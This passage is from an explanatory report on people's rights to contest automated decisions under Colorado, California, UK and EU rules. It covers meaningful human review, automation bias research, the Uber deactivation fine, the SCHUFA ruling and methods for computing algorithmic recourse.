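| Correction | False facts, but not scores, predictions or opinions | General right in privacy law | General right in data protection law |
| Ways to challenge | Human review, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest |

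Colorado's law covers many more decisions than California's. Suppose a loan officer reads our applicant's score, looks through her file and refuses her. Colorado presumes that the score mattered, and she can ask for a review unless the lender proves otherwise. California's rules don't apply if the officer knows how to interpret the score, analyses it along with the other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The UK's safeguards likewise apply only when there is no meaningful human involvement. California also exempts smaller businesses, and its privacy law excludes personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of the data lenders hold. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

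Where California's rules do apply, they can give people something that Colorado's don't. A business must let people either opt out of the automated decision in favour of another process or appeal to a person who can overturn it, and the business chooses which to offer. People who opt out don't have to prove anything, but they must decide before they know the result. Someone with an unusual record might sensibly opt out, but our applicant had no idea that anything was wrong with hers, so an appeal would be worth more to her.

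An employer doesn't have to offer either to job applicants if it uses the software solely to assess whether they can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Kyle Behm's personality test might have qualified for this exception if it predicted performance, and he lacked the evidence to show that it didn't.

The Colorado legislature excluded scores, predictions and opinions from the right to correction. This makes some sense, because a lender can look up whether a payment was made but can't look up the true value of a prediction. The exclusion also does little harm if the organisation has to decide again after correcting the facts. Our applicant couldn't demand that the lender change her 52 to a 60, but she could have the false payment record removed, and the formula would then produce 60. The exclusion hurts people whose complaint is about the score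 itself. A worker whose manager has rated her unfairly may have no false fact to correct, and has to rely on human review.

She can probably at least see her score. The October draft treated scores as personal data that an organisation must hand over on request. The Chamber of Commerce objected that outsiders could use scores to reconstruct a model. The risk is smaller than with what-if queries, because each person learns only the score for her own record.

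Colorado requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a condition California does not place on its human appeal. The August draft would have made the organisation prove that a review was unreasonable, weighing its cost against factors such as the harm to the person and whether the decision could be undone. The draft would have presumed a review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

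The Colorado legislature and attorney general had to fit the new duties around older laws. Lenders can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if they add what is missing, and schools can rely on their existing procedures for student records. Many health care organisations are exempt except when they act as employers, and insurers count as complying with the Act if they follow the state's separate insurance rules. Organisations can leave trade secrets out of the notice if they tell the person that they are withholding something.

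Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes decisions about public benefits but makes a further exception for activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Depending on how the courts read this, people accused of fraud through a system like Michigan's MiDAS might have no right under the Act to learn of the accusation or to have anyone review it.

The UK's Act allows organisations to make most significant decisions automatically, whereas the old Article 22 allowed this in only three situations. But organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, have a person intervene and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, remain more restricted. The Act sets no timetable like Colorado's for these safeguards. It does create a separate right to complain to an organisation about its use of personal data, and the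 organisation must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days. People in the UK can also complain to the data protection regulator or go to court.

In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a lender ignores someone, that person cannot sue under the Act but keeps any claims under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must normally give the organisation 60 days to correct it before taking action. For the first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

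Even this enforcement is on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law that the Act replaced. A court order in the case bars enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and Staney reported on 3 December that the order was still in force. Unless the judge rules before mid-December, nobody will be able to enforce the rights that people in Colorado have under the Act when the new year starts.

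## How to make human review capable of changing the outcome

Suppose our applicant asks the lender for a human review. A loan officer opens her file, finds two missed payments and a score of 52, checks the arithmetic and confirms the refusal. This careful check doesn't help the applicant, because the file contains the same false entry that the formula used. A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer can find out what the system got wrong and is free to act on it.

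### What a reviewer needs

The officer must be able to approve the loan herself, or at least send it to someone who can. Formal authority may not be enough. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

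It is a warning sign when reviewers almost always agree with an automated system, but this proves little unless the organisation knows how often the system is wrong. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99 times in 100. The organisation can learn more by mixing some cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers miss nine out of ten of these errors, their agreement on other cases is very weak evidence that those decisions are correct.

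Reviewers also need the original records. From the summary "two missed payments," the officer cannot tell whose payments they were. The underlying account numbers and addresses would show that one belonged to a different customer. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful human review requires the reviewer to consider the available, relevant "primary evidence."

Some of that evidence will come from the person affected. In one example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease after software predicts that she won't pay. The data include violations of her rental agreement, but not the fact that investigators had cleared her of some of them. Checking whether the software worked properly would achieve nothing, because the software would still lack that fact. The reviewer therefore has to read the tenant's evidence and consider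 whether it changes the result.

The draft sensibly let the reviewer decide which kind of review could make a difference. But a reviewer in a hurry can choose the easier kind, checking the software, and report that it worked as intended. An organisation can spot this by reading a sample of its replies. If reviewers never mention anything that people sent in, they are probably just checking the software.

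Lack of time is easier to detect. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed off denials in batches after software had flagged the claims. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine services. It also said that it denied nobody care, since patients had already had the treatment, but those patients could still have to pay the bill.

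A long review can be superficial too, since a reviewer might leave a file open without reading it. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time rules out a proper review. The August draft in Colorado would have required organisations to record when each review took place, the reviewer's training, the evidence available and a written justification. Kerry Thornhill, commenting on Contestability, also asks organisations to separate the factors behind a score from their own reasons for acting on it. Our lender's officer could copy the factors from her screen, but to give her own reasons she would have to say why two missed payments justified refusing this applicant.

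Under the draft, reviewers would need more expertise when the potential harm was greater, and would be expected to recognise when more evidence would help. A reviewer who knows the scoring formula but has never seen a credit agency's records may not realise that agencies sometimes confuse two people. One way to check reviewers' expertise is to ask them what the system tends to get wrong, because a reviewer who cannot answer is unlikely to notice those errors.

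Finally, organisations must not penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the system. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on a UnitedHealth subsidiary that used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. Managers first expected staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the prediction, and later within 1 per cent. Staff who missed the target risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not decide what the insurer covered. But an employee who judged that a patient needed 22 days, when the algorithm had predicted 20, would have missed the 1 per cent target.

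Even an extra form can discourage reviewers from overruling an automated system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many organisations create the same problem by requiring a written justification only from reviewers who overrule the system. Colorado's August draft avoided this by requiring a written justification for every outcome.

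### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Several recent experiments have tested it on decisions like those in this field.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. They made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices.

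Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with CVs of similar quality, and gave some participants help from a simulated AI system. People who had no help, or help from an unbiased system, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one racial group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Some participants were influenced by recommendations they thought were poor.

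Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions from automated systems, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
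|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training may not solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. The sample was small, and the study had no untrained group, so the training may still have done some good.

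Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found more encouraging results in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. People may defer to advice in general, so replacing the software with a senior colleague might not solve the problem.

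*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff take calls about possible child neglect, see a risk score and decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They could compare the scores with the caller's account and with the family's records, which they could look up themselves.

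Almost all of this research concerns people who make a first decision with a machine's advice. A reviewer who handles a complaint, by contrast, has a specific objection to consider, which ought to make her more alert. But she also knows that a colleague or an expensive system has already reached a conclusion, and she may be reluctant to overturn it. We cannot tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

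They do suggest changing the order in which the reviewer sees information. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept a recommendation, such as asking them to decide before seeing the AI's answer. In their experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although participants liked the most effective ones least. Our lender could give the officer the payment records and the applicant's letter first, and show her the score only after she has written down a provisional view.

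Colorado's August draft went further and banned automated decision-making technology from assisting in a human review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep the ban. This prevents a second model from influencing the person checking the first. Taken literally, it could also deprive the reviewer of useful help, such as a program that searches a long file and finds that one missed payment came from a different address. The Act seems to allow this kind of help, because its definition of the technology excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for certain kinds of human review. These tools also carry a risk, because a summary can omit a document on which the complaint depends, such as a bank statement.

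### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

A lender might object that giving reviewers more freedom to change decisions could make those decisions worse. Statistical models often predict better than people do, and reviewers would have more opportunities to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Good evidence supports this objection. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and to improve it where the people were better.

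Whether a review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong before the review, *c* the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right decisions that she mistakenly reverses. The review helps if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Take a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 5 per cent of right ones. If she checks every decision our lender makes, of which 5 per cent are wrong, she increases the number of errors. But if she reviews only contested decisions, of which 30 per cent are wrong, she cuts it almost in half:

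| | All decisions | Contested decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 5% | 30% |
| Errors she misses | 2% | 12% |
| New errors she makes | 4.75% | 3.5% |
| Wrong after review | 6.75% | 15.5% |

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on people contesting wrong decisions more often than right ones. They will do this more reliably if they can see the facts the decision was based on. The table also counts all errors equally, although wrongly refusing someone a home and wrongly letting a flat to someone who pays late are very different mistakes.

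The strongest reply to the objection is that a reviewer can use facts that weren't in the model's data, such as Yaojun's blood disorder or the tenant's cleared violations, so she doesn't have to predict better than the model from the same data. The objection does apply to a reviewer who has only the model's data and disagrees because of a feeling about the applicant.

Research on bail decisions supports this distinction. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, compared judges with an algorithm that recommended whether to release defendants before trial. It found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' decisions to overrule it were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. There were signs that these judges made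 more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and overreacted less to striking events.

A lender could ask reviewers to name the new or corrected fact behind each reversal. It should allow exceptions, because a reviewer may also find that the lender applied its own rule wrongly. This requirement would not help people who object to the rule itself.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, thinks the usual policies on human oversight do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by software, requiring that officials remain free to overrule it, and requiring that human involvement be meaningful. All three assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues from the experimental evidence that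 they mostly can't do this.

He also concludes that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a biased model by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The vendor and the agency's leaders then avoid the question of whether anyone should use the model at all.

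Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. For our lender, this would mean testing reviewers on files with planted errors before promising customers a human review.

Green's argument works well against treating oversight as a reason to trust a system. It is weaker against letting people ask for a review, which he does not propose to abolish. Even an agency that has justified its algorithm carefully will hold false records about some people, and those people will need someone who can correct the result. A low success rate among reviewers is a reason to improve their working conditions rather than leave people like our applicant with nobody to turn to.

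Reviewers can be harmed too. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to a technological system becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for it, which protects the system's reputation, even though that person may have had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, suddenly in control of the aircraft, reacted wrongly and stalled it. Much of the public discussion was about their errors. She draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

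A loan officer who approves 200 of a model's decisions a day is in a similar position. If one turns out to be discriminatory, the lender can say that a trained employee reviewed it. Elish's argument rests on case studies, so it doesn't show how often blame shifts to reviewers in this way, but it is a reason to keep detailed records of reviews. A log that contains only the officer's name and decision makes it easy to blame her. If it also records how many cases she had that day, what she could see and what happened when she last overruled the model, an investigator can tell whether she was at fault.

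### Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber's drivers need an active account to work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of drivers who had lost access to their accounts. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

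The group added to its complaint in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three fines that the complaint eventually led to. The first, of 10 million euros in December 2023, was for failing to inform drivers properly. The second, of 290 million euros in July 2024, was for transferring drivers' data outside the EU. The third, of 824,990,000 euros, was for the deactivations.

The decision on the third fine is dated 17 August 2026 and became public four days later, when Sterling reported on it for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch authority, to permanent deactivation by computer. The authority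 found that no human was involved in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

Uber disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, a person reviewed such cases before any permanent deactivation, and drivers could dispute a suspension. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also says few drivers were affected, noting that it deactivated 126 people in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The Dutch authority says the violations have stopped.

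The factual dispute over permanent deactivations is for the courts to decide. But Uber's other points do not fully answer the finding. A driver who can dispute a suspension afterwards still loses income from the moment the software blocks the account, before anyone has reviewed the case. The figure of 126 drivers covers only deactivations for one reason in one year, so it excludes everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. Uber's point about the length of the suspensions is stronger, because a ten-minute block affects a driver's life very differently from a two-week one.

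A reviewer who looked at a suspicious detour before the suspension could have asked the driver about it and checked his answer, for example that the police had closed a road. Uber could reduce the risk of a fraudulent driver overcharging more passengers during the check by holding back only the disputed fare, much as US credit card law freezes only the disputed amount.

Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that the review can change the outcome. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whom Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff in its risk team had examined these cases. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge and qualifications the staff had. It therefore treated the decisions as automated.

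The fine does not compensate the drivers for their lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. The decision on deactivations came six years after the complaint, and drivers whom Uber blocked in 2018 have waited eight years.

### When someone else produces the score

Uber ran the software and also controlled the accounts, but in lending, one company often calculates a score and another refuses the loan. This division could leave a person without any rights, because the credit agency can say that it didn't make the decision and the lender can say that one of its employees did.

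The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

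The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to someone with a low score. The EU judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not have the information to give her one.

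Under the judgment, the test is how much the score affects the result, so a human signature at the end of the process isn't decisive. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so lenders' actual behaviour will be important evidence. The overall rate of agreement between scores and lending decisions could be misleading, because a bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score while often refusing people with high scores for other reasons. The relevant figure for a refused customer is how often people with a score like hers got a loan.

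The ruling still allows credit scores under the exceptions in Article 22, and it gives people a claim against the company that has the data. But SCHUFA can only change a score, so the customer also needs the lender to reconsider her application. Unless the two companies arrange this, she can win her dispute with SCHUFA and still not get a loan.

### Legal tests of human involvement

Legal tests of human involvement serve two purposes. Some determine whether a decision counts as automated at all, and if an organisation passes, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Others determine whether a review after a complaint was good enough. A weak review does more harm when it passes the first kind of test, because the person then loses their other rights too.

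A business passes California's test for human involvement, which Zweifel-Keegan compares with Colorado's, if a qualified reviewer analyses the output and can change the decision. The EU's data protection authorities adopted a similar test for Article 22 of the GDPR in their 2018 guidelines. They warned that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

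Colorado's Act has a low threshold for when it applies, and it separately defines the meaningful human review that the organisation must then provide.

| | California | EU guidelines | Colorado's Act | Colorado's August draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, free from steering by management |
| Evidence | Output and other relevant information | All relevant data | Available primary evidence | Also what the person sends in |
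| Competence | Can interpret the output | Competent to change the decision | Trained, and told the system's limits | Expertise in proportion to the harm |
| Deference | Must analyse the output | No token gestures | Must not default to the output | Written reasons for every outcome |
| Someone new | Not required | Not required | Not required | Where feasible |
| Protection from retaliation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes |

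None of the four sets a minimum time per case. That is probably wise, because correcting a false entry may take two minutes, and a minimum would encourage reviewers to leave files open. The rules Colorado adopted in November, however, treat time as evidence of whether a score influenced a hiring decision. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision, and companies measured only recruiters' speed.

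Business groups objected to much of this. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted Colorado to raise its threshold, noting that California's rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that what matters is whether reviewers can overrule the system in practice, and that often agreeing with it should not count against them.

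The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little. But the Polish officials had the power to overrule their system and hardly ever used it. A test that covered only authority would have missed the problem there and at Cigna, where the doctors were fully entitled to approve claims.

Colorado's adopted rules allow an employer to cite cases in which it decided against the software. These cases are useful evidence if the reviewer had a reason. But the rules could also tempt an employer to reject a few recommendations for show, which would improve its statistics and harm the candidates concerned. Written reasons for each case make this harder.

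In October, Crenshaw (2026) complained on the Chamber's behalf that the revised draft on human review was more prescriptive than the Act, describing the Act as requiring only a trained person with the authority to override the decision. But the Act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, to have information about the system's limits and not to default to its output. The Chamber has a better case against the parts of the August draft that had no direct basis in the Act, such as the preference for a reviewer who did not make the original decision. Even so, people are unlikely to judge their own mistakes impartially, and the preference applied only "whenever feasible", which spared small companies with only one qualified employee.

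Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. In testimony on the October draft, Kara Williams of the privacy group EPIC said many of the provisions would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The August draft's example of the shop's credit card supports this worry. If the customer's score was low because of a stranger's missed payment, checking that the software worked would not fix the error unless the customer had already found it and asked for a correction.

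Neither side's comments would have helped Uber's drivers. Colorado's Act covers employment only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, so drivers who work as independent contractors probably have no right to a review under it. California's rules cover independent contractors, but stop applying once a qualified person is involved in the decision.

California's legislature has tried to regulate dismissals more directly. In 2025 it passed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review the output and gather other information, such as supervisors' evaluations and the worker's personnel file. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October as too broad. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried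 again in 2026 with SB 947.

The most valuable part of SB 7's approach is that it would have required someone to gather other information. California's current privacy rules require a reviewer to analyse whatever else is relevant, but she has nothing else to analyse if the file contains only the software's output.

In 2025 the Dutch authority that fined Uber consulted the public on guidance for meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers the design of the software's interface and the organisation of the work, as well as the reviewer. Under this approach, an employer cannot simply blame a reviewer for missing an error if the screen hid the relevant record or her workload left no time to open it.

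The EU has since written several of these conditions into law for platform workers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline anyone for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

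## How to offer steps that will change a future decision

Suppose a reviewer traces both missed payments and finds that they are the applicant's. Her score of 52 is then correct, and the refusal stands under the lender's rule. She can object to the rule, but she has no error to report. She still wants a loan, and she can plan for one only if the lender tells her what would have to be different next time. The lender now owes her recourse, which should come only after someone has checked her record.

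A refused homeowner in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) might ask what led to the refusal, or how he can improve his chances in future. US credit law mostly covers the first question. Lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, but according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can cite income without saying how much more the applicant needs.

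### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the second question into an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the person's present features, *a* a set of changes to them and *f* the model. The task is to

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approved and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

This resembles the search for a counterfactual, but it is limited to *A*(*x*), the set of changes open to this person. That set excludes getting younger, losing a doctorate or holding a fractional number of credit cards.

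Our applicant needs eight more points. Each extra 100 euros a month is worth one point, and each further year in her job is worth two. She can't undo a missed payment, though it will eventually drop off her record. She could gain the eight points by earning 800 euros more a month now, by staying in her job for four more years, or by staying for one more year and earning 600 euros more a month.

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as our lender's formula does. They list the values that each changeable feature could take and calculate in advance how hard each change would be. A standard solver for integer programs then finds the easiest combination of values, one per feature, that gets the person approved, or proves that no combination on the list does. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a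 second per person. To produce alternatives, the program bans the combination of features it has just changed and solves again.

Which steps to offer depends on how the difficulty of a change is measured. Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles of the population. To audit a model, they look at the feature that has to move furthest, so a score of 0.25 means that any way of changing the decision requires a move of at least 25 percentiles on some feature. For advice to individuals, they use a measure that rates the same percentile change as harder near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is rated about six and a half times as difficult as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

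They tried the method on three sets of credit data:

- With records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained a series of models and varied a setting that makes a model use fewer features. Accuracy hardly changed. But the models that used the most features gave everyone some route to approval, while the sparser ones left some people with none, and the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The people without a route had once defaulted on a loan, and the model used a feature that recorded whether a person had ever done so. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording recent defaults instead.
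- With data on 150,000 borrowers, they trained one model on everybody and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve the same share of people. The median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.
- With 1,000 German credit records, they trained a model that didn't use gender. The cost of recourse still differed between men and women who had similar predicted risks and the same actual outcome.

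These are calculations about what people would have to do. Nobody followed the advice, so the experiments can't show whether it would have worked.

### Why a counterfactual is not a plan

The lender has told our applicant that she would have been approved on 3,800 euros a month. Her employer won't give her a raise, so she finds a new job that pays exactly that. Her time in the job falls to zero, so her score is 30 + 38 − 16 + 0 = 52, the same as before. To reach 60 straight away, the new job would have to pay 4,600 euros. After a year in the new job she would still score only 54, the same as if she had spent that year in her old job on her old salary.

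The lender's statement was true, but it described a person who earned more and had also been in the same job for four years. As Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, but in life changing one feature often changes others. They show that, in general, making the listed changes is guaranteed to produce the person in the counterfactual only if those changes affect no other feature.

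The side effects of a change can also make a smaller change enough. In one of the paper's examples, a bank approves people whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least 225,000 dollars. An applicant has a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, which gives 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to their savings. That raise is enough, because it brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

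Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest approved person. For each possible action, their method works out the consequences in three steps:

1. It infers what is particular to this person. The rule predicts savings of 22,500 dollars on her salary and she has 25,000, so she has 2,500 more than expected.
2. It applies the action, here a salary of 85,000.
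3. It recalculates everything that depends on salary and keeps her particular difference, which gives savings of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The method also separates features that people can change directly, such as savings, from those that change only when something else does, such as a credit score. In a test on German credit data, the advice for one 32-year-old man was to wait a year and ask for 800 dollars less. Under the ordinary counterfactual, he would have had to wait six years. Across 50 refused applicants, by the researchers' own measure, following advice taken from counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than following the method's advice under one type of model, and 65 per cent more under another.

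A job change is harder to model because it alters both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues mention this case but leave it for later work. Our lender could apply a simple rule that any change of employer resets length of employment to zero, and give people two figures, one for a raise and one for a new job.

### What the lender would have to know

This kind of causal model consists of a diagram showing which features affect which others, and equations for calculating those effects. Karimi and colleagues admit that organisations rarely know either. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. A later method needs only the diagram, but it offers a high probability of success, not a guarantee.

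The equations matter because a small mistake in them can ruin the advice. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that looks at the gap between income and spending. Suppose it requires a gap of 1,000 euros a month and an applicant has 500. Advising her to earn 500 more works only if her spending stays the same. If she spends half of every extra euro, she needs to earn 1,000 more, and if she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

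Even excellent data may not show what will happen to one person. Plečko and colleagues demonstrate this with algebra describing two imaginary worlds, which can be illustrated with a training course. In each world, half the people take the course. They score 1 on average and the others score 0, with the same spread around both averages. The pass mark is 1. In the first world, the course adds a point to everybody's score. In the second, it helps weak candidates and holds back strong ones, so that someone who would score half a point above the average for people who don't take it would score half a point below the average for people who do. A person who would score 0.5 without the course would therefore score 1.5 with it in the first world and pass, but would still score 0.5 in the second and fail. The two worlds produce identical statistics, and even a randomised trial of the course could not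 distinguish them.

Plečko and colleagues call repeated observations of the same people recourse data, and have developed methods for learning from them. They also correct earlier work's assumption that everything unobserved about a person stays the same between attempts. A student who retakes an exam after going to office hours has the same ability as before, but may have slept worse or be under more stress. Advice should therefore include the probability that it will work, even if the model and the cut-off never change.

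Many lenders already have some recourse data, because refused customers apply again. A lender could compare each customer's two applications to learn how the rest of a person's record usually changes when her income rises. People who reapply are probably more confident or better off than those who give up, so the lender would have to be careful about applying the results to everyone.

### People who cannot reach the cut-off

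A pensioner who can't go back to work applies to the same lender. He receives 1,100 euros a month, has one missed payment and no job, so he scores 30 + 11 − 8 + 0 = 33. When the missed payment drops off his record, his score will rise to 41, which is still too low. Nothing else that affects his score will change, so the lender has in effect refused him for good.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find such people before an organisation starts using a model. For each person, the method lists every combination of features she could reach, called her reachable set, and runs the model on all of them. If every combination leads to a refusal, she has no recourse. The pensioner's reachable set contains only two points, with scores of 33 and 41. The method works for any type of model because it needs only the model's outputs, and the same sets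 can be used to compare many models.

Kothari and colleagues built the sets using only constraints that nobody could dispute. For example, a person's age can't fall, they can't be both married and single, and gaining three years of account history also makes them three years older. Real people face many other limits, so the true share without recourse must be at least as high as the share they found. They recommend using the check to expose bad models but warn against using it to certify good ones.

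They applied it to three sets of credit data. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) later used the same data and reported different figures for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table gives the percentage of refused people who had no route to approval.

| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost, 2023 | XGBoost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
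| Home equity loans | 22.2 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| German credit | 7.4 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6 | 0.2 | 16.5 | 11.5 |

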